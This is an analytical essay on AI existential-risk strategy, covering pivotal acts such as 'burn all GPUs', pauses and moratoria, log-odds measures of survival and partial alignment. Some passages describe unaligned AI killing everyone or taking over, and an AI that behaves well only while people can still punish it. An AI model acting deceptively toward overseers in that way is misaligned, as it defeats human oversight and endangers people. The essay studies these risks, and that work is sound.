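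A pivotal act can therefore fall short of a decisive end. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. The world is still in danger, because the researchers have not yet solved the alignment problem and might fail. But together they do 500,000 years of work each calendar year, whereas without the speedup they would have had to keep pace with everyone else.

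The definition is strict because Yudkowsky expects people to stretch the term. Suppose a donor offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher wants to write a paper that is sure to succeed, perhaps on how self-driving trucks will affect employment. The researcher can argue that the paper qualifies because unemployment could slow economic growth, slower growth could make countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each step is possible, but truck drivers' jobs are one influence among many on growth, and growth is one influence among many on relations between countries, so the paper will hardly affect whether humanity survives. If "pivotal" covered every project that could be justified this way, donors would be paying for work that universities would have done anyway.

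This is a good reason to distrust long chains of influence, but it doesn't support the permanence claim. Yudkowsky calls the one-point card highly desirable, and eighty such cards would do as much as the pivotal one. The category is a rule of thumb for choosing projects, and he accepts that nobody would need it if people could put solid numbers on what each project achieves.

This rule of thumb can mislead. In the discussion under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), one commenter objects that the definition rules out useful questions, such as which small changes would together shift the whole situation. The commenter's example is a process with an 80% chance of getting a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. No single step would be pivotal, but the process could change how most of the industry behaves within a few years.

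### The argument that no weak system could perform one

In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that nobody could end the danger from AI by using an AI too weak to be dangerous itself. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can.

1. Soon after one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, others will be able to do the same. Yudkowsky suggests five more within two years.
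2. A single unaligned system at that level could kill everyone. A developer that makes its own system safe therefore protects nobody unless something stops the others.
3. Stopping the others takes more power than people have now. If they could do it by themselves, they could do it today, but their opponents are about as powerful as they are.
4. An AI that made up the difference would have to do things that people could not work out how to do.
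5. An AI with such abilities is not safe merely because it is weak. The skills that it needs for the task also work for other tasks, just as a system that can drive red cars can drive blue ones.

Yudkowsky concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts". In his view, somebody must align a system that is already dangerous, and must succeed on the first attempt that matters, because a serious enough failure would leave nobody to try again.

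The usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which companies train AI. Yudkowsky does not recommend doing this. The example is meant to show roughly how much power a pivotal act requires, though he thinks it slightly overstates the amount. It can also be used to test proposals. An AI that explains science to people on social media might be safe and useful, but it would fail the test because it would not stop a careless company from building an unaligned system six months later.

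The third premise is the easiest to doubt. People's power to stop dangerous projects depends on what governments and the public believe, and those beliefs can change without superhuman AI. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), an earlier post by Critch, describes a trade-off in which more technical ability reduces the need for political ability, and vice versa. At the extremes, someone with unlimited technical ability would need no political support and a ruler of the whole world would need no advanced AI, but any realistic plan needs some of both. An AI too weak to destroy every chip might still produce evidence that persuades governments to control chips.

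Yudkowsky's argument shows that a weak AI could not end the danger while everyone else carried on as before. It does not rule out ending the danger by persuading governments to act. Anyone who proposes this has to explain why governments would act in time, and *AGI Ruin* is right that a safe product from one company is not an adequate explanation.

### Christiano's objection

In a reply to *AGI Ruin*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejected the search for a pivotal act because he thinks aligned AI systems could reduce the risk in several ordinary ways at once. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned systems are, and take up the opportunities that an unaligned system would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if aligned systems have already secured vulnerable computers and made the easy profits, a new unaligned system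 will find it harder to gain power.

The two-rate model shows how such contributions could combine. Suppose that research raises the arrival rate of safety from 2% to 3% a year, and that the demonstrations and the lost opportunities each lower the 5% hazard rate by one percentage point. The research alone would raise the chance of survival from 29% to about 38%, and either of the others alone would raise it to 33%. All three together would make the two rates equal and raise the chance to 50%. These figures are invented, but no single contribution has to be decisive in the model.

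Christiano's view depends on aligned systems keeping up with unaligned ones. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* similarly suggests that a safe leading AI could protect people through vaccines, deterrence and better cooperation, and could use its head start to extend its lead. But the commenter adds that safety takes time and money, so less cautious projects might overtake the safe one. Attack may also be easier than defence, since closing most openings may not help much if an unaligned system needs only one.

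Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree mainly about how AI will develop. If AI improves gradually, well-tested systems can help people check and contain slightly stronger ones, and small advantages have time to accumulate. If one system suddenly gains abilities far beyond all others, there may be no aligned systems strong enough to compete with it.

### Critch's distributed process

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity needs a large change of direction and that no weak system could bring it about alone. But Critch objects to having a single company, person or AI make the whole change, and proposes aiming for a "pivotal outcome" that many institutions reach together.

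Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to destroy any hardware that appears to be running a rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a "pivotal process" if some companies designed the devices, others built them and various states installed them on their own territory. Critch claims that attempting the cooperative version would be safer and more practical than a plan by one laboratory, but not that this particular system would be enough or that humanity will manage the cooperation it requires.

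A plan can do harm long before anyone carries it out. Suppose that an AI company intends to use its first powerful system to disable all its competitors. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch expects the company to attract employees who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. They will cooperate badly with outsiders, and as the company grows they will start to distrust one another. Once they have a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. People at other companies will learn of the plan, if only from employees who change jobs, and will fear for their property and even their lives. They will then take more risks to build a powerful system first. States, which have armies, might well react in the same way.

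The act's benefit has to outweigh this harm. Suppose that the plan raises the hazard rate from 5% to 8% a year for the five years before it is ready. The chance of surviving those years falls from 78% to 67%. If humanity would otherwise have had a 29% chance of surviving from then on, the act would need to raise that chance to about 33% to make up for the earlier loss. An act that would almost certainly work would easily justify that loss. But by Yudkowsky's own argument, the act would require an AI capable of killing everyone, which its makers would have to align on the first attempt. The plan would cause the fear and racing whether or not they succeeded.

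Critch also finds a gap in a common argument for such plans. The argument is that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets others continue, somebody will eventually build an unsafe one, so the first group should destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts both premises, except that the second should be about the world, rather than the first group, letting others continue. But Critch denies that the conclusion follows, because a company could instead show its new capabilities to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation. Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet, but thinks AI developers should not be the ones who plan to build or use them.

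Several commenters replied that this was pessimism about politics, not a fallacy. One wrote, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who consider a pivotal act usually expect most institutions to ignore the danger, so telling them that the task belongs to the United Nations does not help.

In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounds gentle only because the description is vague. He said someone would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. He chose "burn all GPUs" to be open about how frightening such measures are. Another commenter, who works on secure hardware, thought engineers could protect the monitoring system against hackers fairly well, but doubted that anyone could say what counts as evidence of a rogue AI. A system that reacted too readily would attack innocent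 targets, perhaps in China or Russia, and one that reacted too slowly would miss the real threat.

Another reply is that "safer" can mean either less likely to cause a disaster or more likely to prevent one. A process with many participants may be safer in the first sense but less safe in the second, because it is more likely to be too slow. For example, American regulators held back new tests in the early months of COVID-19. This reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but it left the country without tests while the disease spread.

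Critch's warning about intentions still holds after these replies, because it does not depend on whether the immune system would work. The case for the process itself is weaker. Spreading the work across many states makes it less alarming to each of them, but the finished system would still need the power to switch off anyone's computers, and somebody would have to control it.

### Ending the danger by prohibition

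According to *AGI Ruin*, the time limit could be lifted without a pivotal act only if progress in both chips and algorithms stopped completely worldwide. In 2022 Yudkowsky did not believe people could simply decide to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares now argue for a worldwide ban, though Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

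*Deconfusing Pauses* distinguishes a long global moratorium, as a "theory of victory", from measures that only slow AI down. A theory of victory is an account of how the danger finally ends. A moratorium can end the danger only if it lasts forever or until something makes AI safe. Critics object to the force needed to maintain it and to what people would lose while it lasted.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who is optimistic about alignment, doubts that a worldwide pause is achievable and thinks one would be dangerous. Every country could gain enormous wealth and military power by breaking the agreement, so only something close to a world government could enforce it, and that government might become a permanent tyranny. Belrose puts the chance of such a tyranny at roughly 30–40% if the pause succeeds, and the risk of existential catastrophe from alignment failure at 1–2%.

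On those figures, a ban would be a terrible choice. But someone who accepted the two-rate model's starting point of a 71% chance of catastrophe would prefer a 35% chance of tyranny, even if tyranny were as bad as extinction. The objection therefore depends at least as much on Belrose's confidence about alignment as on the dangers of enforcement.

Critics of Belrose's estimate also ask whether it assumes enforcement by an international body with its own armed forces and control over chip production, or an ordinary treaty under which the parties inspect one another. Belrose thinks the treaty might be enough but probably would not be. The enforcement needed may also change over time. Inspectors can watch a few giant data centres without watching ordinary people, but they would have to watch everybody if a dangerous system could run on a home computer, so a ban that is compatible with freedom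 for twenty years may not be for two hundred.

Bostrom compares several ways of stopping AI development and finds that the more completely a ban stops it, the harder the ban may be to lift. If the leading developer pauses on its own, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Such a pause needs no enforcement and carries little risk of becoming permanent, but it cannot end the danger. A government moratorium can last longer, though it may exempt the armed forces and so push AI into secret military projects. A strict international ban has no such exemption, so it also leaves nowhere for development to resume if the ban outlives its purpose.

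One reason a ban might never end is ordinary procrastination. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Each generation of leaders could likewise put off building superintelligence. A ban that lasted for ever might count as an existential catastrophe if people permanently lost most of what they could have achieved with safe AI.

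(Supporters of a pause reply that they do not want a fixed term or an eternal ban. They want to lift it when the world agrees either that AI is safe or that the risk is worth taking.)

### What delay costs people alive today

Even a ban that ended on time would have a cost. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom thinks that an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. The paper counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Suppose that they have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, and that launching it has a probability x of killing everyone. Launching now then raises their life expectancy if

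(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching at once with never launching, so it is an argument against a permanent halt. It does not rule out a long delay. Bostrom's basic timing model has the same structure as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, with ordinary deaths in place of the background risk of extinction. Without superintelligence people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year, after a successful launch they die at a rate m₁ of 0.07%, and safety research lowers the risk of the launch at a rate r. Average life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

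(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk today is 50%, the formula gives these results.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting does not help most people now alive if safety research is very slow, because they would die before it achieved much, and a short wait is enough if it is fast. Bostrom also expects the fastest progress to come just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then study that system directly. The paper therefore tends to favour developing AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment.

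In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström strongly criticises this conclusion. Bostrom's model leaves out future generations, which were the main reason for fearing extinction in his earlier work. It also measures how long and how well people live, not what they want. Häggström expects that most people would think it absurd to be offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030. Many of them care about what happens after their deaths. Bostrom also never mentions consent, while Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step.

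Bostrom acknowledges that the paper covers only part of the question, and that he left out a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, for lack of space. That analysis could reach a very different result. In 2003 Bostrom showed that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes their existence more likely. On that view, a century-long moratorium is a small loss compared with extinction, provided that it lowers the risk and is eventually lifted.

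## Measuring progress in log-odds of survival

Hardly any AI safety project would end the danger by itself, so people who fund or work on one need a way to measure what it achieves. Percentage points, the obvious unit, are awkward for anyone who thinks survival very unlikely. If the chance of survival is 0.1%, a project that doubles it adds only a tenth of a point and looks like a waste of time. In April 2022 Yudkowsky proposed using log-odds instead, so that doubling a tiny chance counts for as much as raising an even chance to two in three. He made the proposal in a very gloomy, partly joking post, but Christiano, who rejects most of the gloom, also likes the unit.

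### Odds and bits

If p is the probability of survival, the odds of survival are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are

log₂(p/(1 − p)).

With logarithms in base 2, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the odds of survival. An even chance of survival is 0 bits. An 80% chance has odds of 4 to 1, which is 2 bits, and a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4, which is −2 bits. The scale has no top or bottom, since certain survival would be plus infinity and certain catastrophe minus infinity.

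Three very different changes are each worth about one bit.

| Chance of survival | Odds before | Odds after | Gain in points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 98 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 67% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 17 | 1.00 |
| 98% to 99% | 49 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 1 | 1.01 |

Out of 1,000 worlds, raising the probability of survival from 1% to 2% increases the number that survive from 10 to 20, and raising it from 98% to 99% reduces the number of catastrophes from 20 to 10. In the two-rate model, where the odds of survival are s/h, halving the hazard rate h doubles those odds, which adds exactly one bit to the log-odds.

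Bits are also easier to add than percentage points. Three projects that each double the odds of survival are together worth three bits, which would raise a 1% chance of survival to 7.5% or a 50% chance to 89%. This assumes that each project still doubles the odds after the others have done so.

Applying log-odds to extinction predates Yudkowsky's post. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) considers an extinction that happens only if several things all go wrong, so its probability is the product of their probabilities. When that product is small, its log-odds are roughly the sum of the separate logarithms, and halving any one of the probabilities lowers the log-odds by about one bit. The author wanted a scale on which each step would deserve the same spending, but admitted to having made no good case for using log-odds.

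### The logistic success curve

Log-odds can't be such a scale if what people want is survival, because a bit is worth much more in some situations than in others. Solving the formula for p gives

p = 1/(1 + 2⁻ᵇ),

where b is the number of bits. A graph of p against b is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky calls it the logistic success curve, a phrase that he had already used in the title of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue about building secure computer systems.

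| Log-odds now | Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 bits | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| −5 bits | 3.0% | 5.9% | 2.9 |
| −2 bits | 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 0 bits | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 2 bits | 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 5 bits | 97.0% | 98.5% | 1.5 |

Calculus gives the exact slope. Using natural logarithms, let x = ln p − ln(1 − p). Then

dx/dp = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)),

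so dp/dx = p(1 − p). This is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25. At 1% and at 99% it is about 0.01, so a small gain in log-odds adds 25 times as much probability in the middle of the curve as at either of those points.

Suppose a donor will pay $1 million for each percentage point of survival. The donor would then pay $16.7 million for a project that adds one bit if the chance of survival starts at 50%, just under $1 million if it starts at 1%, and about $100,000 if it starts at 0.1%. To decide what to pay, the donor therefore needs to know the starting chance of survival as well as the number of bits.

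### The "Death With Dignity" post

Yudkowsky published the post on April 1, 2022, under a headline announcing "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He thought humanity was so far down the left-hand end of the curve that doubling its chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He must have meant a chance that rounds to zero, since no project could gain a bit if the chance were exactly zero, but he did not give the unrounded figure. One commenter said they would be shocked if it were as low as one in a billion. Both 0.1% and one in a billion round to 0%, but reaching an even chance takes about ten bits from the first and about thirty from the second.

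Yudkowsky expected people to lose heart at such odds. He proposed that they give up survival as an emotional goal and aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, measured in log-odds of survival. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% then gains one bit of dignity. When an imaginary questioner asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death without a hopeless fight, he replies that this would hardly raise the odds of survival. He agrees that enough bits of dignity would add up to survival, though he tells readers not to get their hopes up.

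He counts talking openly about the danger as dignified. He had tried for some time to avoid alarming people and thought it had not helped. He also suspects that any world that survives does so partly because people talked about the problem, even though some listeners might have panicked.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short reconstruction of the argument, explains why people might replace the goal of survival. People who care about survival but see no decent chance of it often do nothing, even if some action would help a little. They could try to change their psychology, which would be ideal but rarely works. They could change their beliefs by persuading themselves that some plan will probably succeed. Or they could change their goal to raising the log-odds of survival. A new goal may lead them to choose differently, but a false belief is more dangerous because it affects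 their other beliefs, and someone who insists that a plan will work will also make worse predictions about AI.

The new goal gives partial credit even though the outcome is binary. A researcher can almost never say that their work made the difference between survival and catastrophe, but can say that it contributed half a bit. Probability also gives partial credit, such as for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. Bits have an advantage near the ends of the curve, where changes in probability are so small that people round them away.

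Yudkowsky also wanted to stop desperate people from doing terrible things. Someone might reason that if the world is about to end, lying to the public or breaking other moral rules is justified as long as it could help. He replied that such schemes don't work in real life because actions have side effects, and asked why anyone would give up their ethics for a plan that won't even save the world. In the comments, one reader suggested last-ditch measures such as halting the supply of computer chips indefinitely and undoing several years of progress in making them. Yudkowsky asked how likely these measures were to work, and how likely the world was to survive if they gave it three or six more years. The reader admitted that the odds were low.

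Another reader was willing to break moral rules for an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of survival. Somebody replied that people mostly misjudge such small gains, and tend to be wrong even about whether the effect is good or bad. This matters more when people count in bits, because a tiny effect can then look large. If the chance of survival is 2 in 100,000, a scheme that adds 1 in 100,000 gains 0.6 bits. If the scheme instead subtracts 1 in 100,000, it loses a full bit. Counting in bits therefore doesn't protect against desperate schemes, and Yudkowsky relies on a separate moral rule to exclude them.

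Because the post appeared on April Fool's Day, readers argued about how much of it was a joke. A colleague at MIRI explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and the answer to the final question were jokes. In that answer, Yudkowsky pretends that everything before it was an April Fool's joke. The rest of the post was his honest view, and he was recommending the framing to people who shared his pessimism. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity or to agree with him. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

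### Agreeing about progress without agreeing about the danger

The forecast in the post drew strong criticism. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, which its author decided to write after reading the post, calls the view that everyone is virtually certain to die soon both wrong and very damaging if many people adopt it. But one can reject the forecast and still favor measuring progress in log-odds, as Christiano did in a comment. He disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its words, but he liked the idea of valuing actions by how much they improve the log-odds of survival.

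One of his reasons is that people with different forecasts can still agree on how much a result helps. Suppose that Yudkowsky puts the risk of catastrophe at 99% and Christiano puts it at 20%, and that researchers then find a practical way to understand what an AI knows about the world. If it works very well, Christiano's estimate might fall by half, from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's by about a hundredth, from 99% to 98%. Yet the log-odds of survival rise by similar amounts, 1.2 bits on Christiano's figures and 1.0 on Yudkowsky's, so the two nearly agree on how much the discovery helped, even though they disagree about how much remains to be done.

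The researchers at MIRI could use the unit in the same way. One more bit would raise the chance of survival by 17 percentage points for the person who put failure at 66%, and by 2 points for the one who put it at 98%.

Another commenter compared the problem to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 gives everyone log₂10, or 3.3, bits of information. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials then thinks 6.6 bits remain, while someone who thinks it has ten thinks about 30 remain. A third commenter made the same point about people swimming ashore from a plane crash, who may disagree about whether land is five miles away or a thousand but can agree on how far they have swum.

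These comparisons assume that the same step is worth the same number of bits to everyone, and that needs an argument. Someone else in the discussion offered one. Suppose that alignment succeeds if the quality of research exceeds some threshold T, and that the quality people will achieve is uncertain and follows a logistic distribution with mean m and width w. The natural log-odds of success are then

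(m − T)/w.

Work that raises the mean by one unit adds 1/w to the log-odds of survival, wherever the threshold T is. An optimist who thinks T is low and a pessimist who thinks it is high therefore agree on how many bits the work adds.

The result depends on the shape of the distribution. Extreme results are rarer under a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, than under a logistic one. With a normal distribution, raising the mean by one standard deviation adds 2.4 bits of log-odds for someone who thinks the mean is exactly at the threshold, and 4.1 bits for someone who thinks it is three standard deviations below. So the pessimist would give the same work more credit than the optimist.

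Pessimists can also give the same advance far fewer bits than optimists do. Christiano thinks that he and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how doomed humanity is anyway, not about how much a given advance would help. Yet in a discussion published in November 2021, Yudkowsky said that almost everybody in the field was doing work that would predictably be useless for superintelligence. He would give no bits to a technique that fails completely at that level, however many an optimist would give it. Measuring progress in bits is much less useful when people disagree about whether a technique works at all than when they disagree only about how hard the whole problem is.

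Christiano's other main reason is that a project can matter much more if there is a good surprise. Suppose that the chance of survival is 0.1% and that a project adds three bits, which raises it to 0.8%. If the problem then turns out to be easier than anyone thought, and this is worth another eight bits, the chance of survival is 67% with the project and 20% without it. The project adds 47 percentage points in that case, compared with 0.7 if there is no surprise. Christiano therefore recommends this way of counting to people who think things look bleak, because it gives them a reason to do work that would help in many possible futures without assuming that any particular one will come about.

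### When log-odds and probability disagree

If the baseline is known and the gains are certain, log-odds and probability rank projects in the same order, because a higher probability always means higher log-odds. Suppose the baseline is 1%, and one project raises the chance of survival to 2% while another raises it to 1.5%. The first is better on both measures, since it gains 1 percentage point, or 1.01 bits, and the second gains 0.5 percentage points, or 0.59 bits. Some readers of the post wondered what the logarithm was for, and it makes no difference to a choice like this.

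The choice between log-odds and probability matters when people are unsure of the baseline. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the chance of survival is 1%, because alignment is very hard, or 50%, because it is easier. Project A adds one bit, but only if alignment is very hard. Project B adds half a bit, but only if alignment is easier.

| | Chance in the 1% world | Chance in the 50% world | Gain in expected survival | Expected bits |
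|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 1% to 1.98% | No change | 0.5 points | 0.5 |
| Project B | No change | 50% to 58.6% | 4.3 points | 0.25 |

Someone who maximises expected bits will choose A, although B would raise the chance of survival nearly nine times as much (by about 4.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for A).

Counting in bits can mislead strong pessimists even more. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the chance of survival is 0.1%, but allows a 10% chance that it is 50%. A project that would gain one bit in the first case is worth 0.9 expected bits, while a project that would gain half a bit in the second is worth 0.05. But the second project raises the overall chance of survival by 0.86 percentage points, and the first by only 0.09. One commenter on the post noticed the general problem. Normally it makes sense to favour projects that would work if one's gloomy model is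 wrong, because effort can change the outcome most in that case. Counting in bits removes this reason, since a bit counts the same whatever the starting chance of survival.

Averaging the probabilities across possible worlds before converting to log-odds resolves the conflict. In the example with two equally likely worlds, the overall chance of survival is 25.5%. Project A raises it to 26.0%, a gain of 0.04 bits, and project B raises it to 29.8%, a gain of 0.31 bits, so B is better by both measures. The conflict also disappears if one project gains more bits than the other in every possible world, since it then leaves a higher chance of survival in each. In other cases, people have to consider where on the curve a project would gain its bits.

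### Log-odds as a goal and as a rule of thumb

A commenter on the post raised a more formal objection, that maximising log-odds is incoherent. An even lottery between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives an overall chance of 0.55%, so it is better than a flat 0.5%. But the log-odds of 0.1% and 1% are −9.96 and −6.63 bits, which average −8.30, so the flat 0.5%, at −7.64 bits, ranks higher by average log-odds. The ranking therefore depends on whether one calculates the log-odds before or after learning the lottery's result, even though humanity's overall chance is the same.

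This could make people avoid information. Suppose a researcher could run a test to find out whether the chance of survival is 0.1% or 1%, and both are equally likely. Before the test, the overall chance is 0.55%, or −7.50 bits. Afterwards, the log-odds will average −8.30 bits. By this measure the test counts as an average loss of 0.8 bits, although it does no harm and might help people choose better projects. That would be a strange result for Yudkowsky, who wants people to keep facing reality.

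The distortion reverses above 50%. A 50/50 gamble between survival chances of 99% and 99.9% gives an overall chance of 99.45%, which is worse than a fixed 99.5%, but its average log-odds are higher. Someone maximising expected bits would be too cautious when survival is unlikely and too willing to gamble when it is likely.

The objection rests on a standard result in decision theory. *The Bayesian Mindset* explains that people either act as if they were maximising the expected value of something they care about, or make choices that are inconsistent or have some other unappealing feature. If survival and catastrophe are the only possible outcomes and each has a fixed value, expected value rises linearly with the probability of survival. A nonlinear measure of that probability, such as log-odds, therefore cannot replace expected value as the final goal.

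One commenter answered that a unit of measurement need not measure value. People count their wealth in dollars without thinking that every dollar is worth the same to them. A longer reply defended log-odds as a short-term rule by comparing a small chance of survival to a gambler's bankroll.

*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* illustrates the comparison with a player who starts with $100 and bets on 100 flips of a fair coin. Heads returns three times the stake and tails returns nothing. Betting everything each time gives the highest expected winnings, but a single tail leaves the player with nothing. If the coin comes up heads exactly 50 times, the best plan is to bet a quarter of the bankroll on each flip, which turns $100 into about $36,000, while betting half would leave the player with $100. Gamblers call this way of choosing the fraction the Kelly criterion.

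According to the reply, a similar rule makes sense for survival if people expect more opportunities to improve the log-odds, do not expect to gain a large amount of probability at once, and will eventually reach the part of the curve where further gains shrink. Suppose that the chance of survival is 1% unless people do more, and that a gamble has a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of reducing it to zero. If no other opportunities are coming, the gamble is slightly favourable, because it raises the expected chance from 1% to 1.02%. But suppose that ten later projects will each add one bit. Without the gamble, they raise the chance of survival from 1% to 91%. With the gamble, they raise it to 95% if the gamble succeeds, but it stays at zero if the gamble fails. The overall chance with the gamble is therefore 49%, which is 42 points lower than without it.

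The gamble also fails by the log-odds rule, since losing everything means losing infinitely many bits. Here the short-term rule leads to the choice with the best long-term chance. The reply does not claim that log-odds are what ultimately matters. A later comment in the same exchange described the approach as maximizing log-odds in the short term and probability in the long term, at least until humanity is no longer at the bottom of the curve.

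A comment under *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* points out that Kelly betting makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, but gives the highest expected utility only to someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. The analogy with money is limited because survival has no such utility. The example calls for caution because probability cannot exceed 100%. Doubling the chance of survival early therefore adds little if later work would have made survival likely anyway, while losing that chance early makes all the later work useless.

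The original objector also suggested that people who expected to gain many bits later should already think survival likely. Someone who knows that ten more bits are coming should put the chance of survival at 91% today, because a forecast has to include future work. This is right, but the rule can still hold. Suppose that the chance of survival is 0.1% without further help, and that there is only a 1% chance that the ten later projects will happen. The overall chance is then 0.6%, still very pessimistic. Accepting the gamble would lower it to 0.44%, so even a small chance of later progress can make an early gamble a bad idea.

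The objector also agreed that improving the log-odds is a good rule of thumb for finding better plans step by step. Partial credit can be a useful guide even when the final result is all or nothing. For example, some computer programs solve puzzles that may have hundreds of conditions by changing one part of a proposed solution at a time to reduce the number of conditions it violates. A nearly correct answer is still wrong, but counting the remaining violations can make the right one easier to find than only checking whether the puzzle is solved. Engineers likewise train game-playing AI by rewarding it for collecting keys or clearing levels, although the aim is to finish the game.

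### Whether the framing helps people keep working

Even if log-odds are a sensible unit, people may not want to work for "dignity". In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right aim is to maximise the log-odds of survival. He objects to the slogan, which he finds depressing. A web search for "dying with dignity" mostly brings up terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, having accepted death instead of fighting it. Ladish prefers an image from card games, in which a losing player looks for any draw that could still win. He adds that a leading alignment researcher told him they had lost motivation because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail.

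Many commenters on the original post felt the same way. One said that giving up hope made it harder to fight, and that if humanity survived, people would regret having made dignity their goal. But another reader decided to try to solve alignment after realising that the experts had no plan, and another was relieved to stop pretending that things would probably work out. These few reports come from people who chose to comment, so they show that the framing affects people differently but not which reaction is more common. A commenter who worked with Yudkowsky concluded that people should try several framings and keep whichever helps them.

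The best answer to Ladish concerns people's judgement rather than their mood. A commenter on Ladish's post argued that people who see a 0% chance of survival under either of two plans may still be able to tell that one is more dignified. If the first plan is worth three units of dignity and the second four, they can choose the second and do some good, even though they could not have detected the difference in the chance of survival. The commenter called this the crux and accepted that the framing makes little sense to anyone who doubts that people have this ability.

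There is some reason to doubt this. People can often recognise honest reasoning or careful work, and both probably help. But a plan can also seem dignified because it is respectable or because friends admire it, and neither respectability nor admiration improves the odds of survival. Someone who claims one bit of progress for a project still has to explain how it would double those odds.

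## Partial alignment and thresholds of unknown height

How many bits a piece of alignment research is worth depends on what happens if people solve only part of the problem. If a half-aligned superintelligence gave people half of what they wanted, every advance would help. But if it killed everyone, researchers could solve most of the problem and still save nobody.

### Whether a partly aligned AI would be partly good

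The answer depends on what "partly aligned" means. If it means that a system has a 95% chance of being fully aligned and a 5% chance of being hostile, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving it. If it means that a system behaves well on 95% of the occasions when it could do irreversible harm, and there are 100 independent occasions, the chance that it behaves well on all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. It could also mean that a system shares most human values but lacks one. A system that wanted people to be safe and comfortable but did not care whether they were free might lock them up for ever.

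Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI could act nicely 95% of the time, now or in the near future, for many reasons that would not lead to a good outcome. For example, it might behave well only while people can still punish it. They think that only a designer who understood the system well could give it some tolerance for error, and that developers today lack that understanding.

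Other people also set the standard below perfection. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* requires only that people become able to get a significant portion of superintelligence's benefits. An AI with some flaws could meet this standard, just as a parachute with a small tear can still bring someone down safely, but half a parachute does not provide half the safety.

Some near misses might be worse than complete failure. An AI that didn't care about people might kill them quickly, while one that valued human life but misunderstood it might keep people alive in conditions they hated. Both would be existential catastrophes, but the possibility that the second would be worse is a reason to doubt that every step towards alignment improves the outcome.

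### One critical try, and what people can learn before it

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect partial alignment to fail because researchers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to take over. The system that matters most is the first one powerful enough that people could not undo its mistakes, and it will differ from the weaker ones in many important ways. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a mature science would struggle to deal with all these differences in advance, and they compare current AI research to alchemy.

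This argument does not require AI to improve suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that machine intelligence has thresholds, but call this a guess. In their book's fictional story, an AI called Sable causes a catastrophe although it is not far beyond human ability.

In his reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano distinguished the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try from the claim that they cannot learn from trial and error before then. He thinks Yudkowsky conflates the two. Christiano accepts that there may be only one critical try but expects people to learn a great deal beforehand. Similarly, the first crew to land on the Moon had to land safely on its first attempt, but NASA had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface two months earlier.

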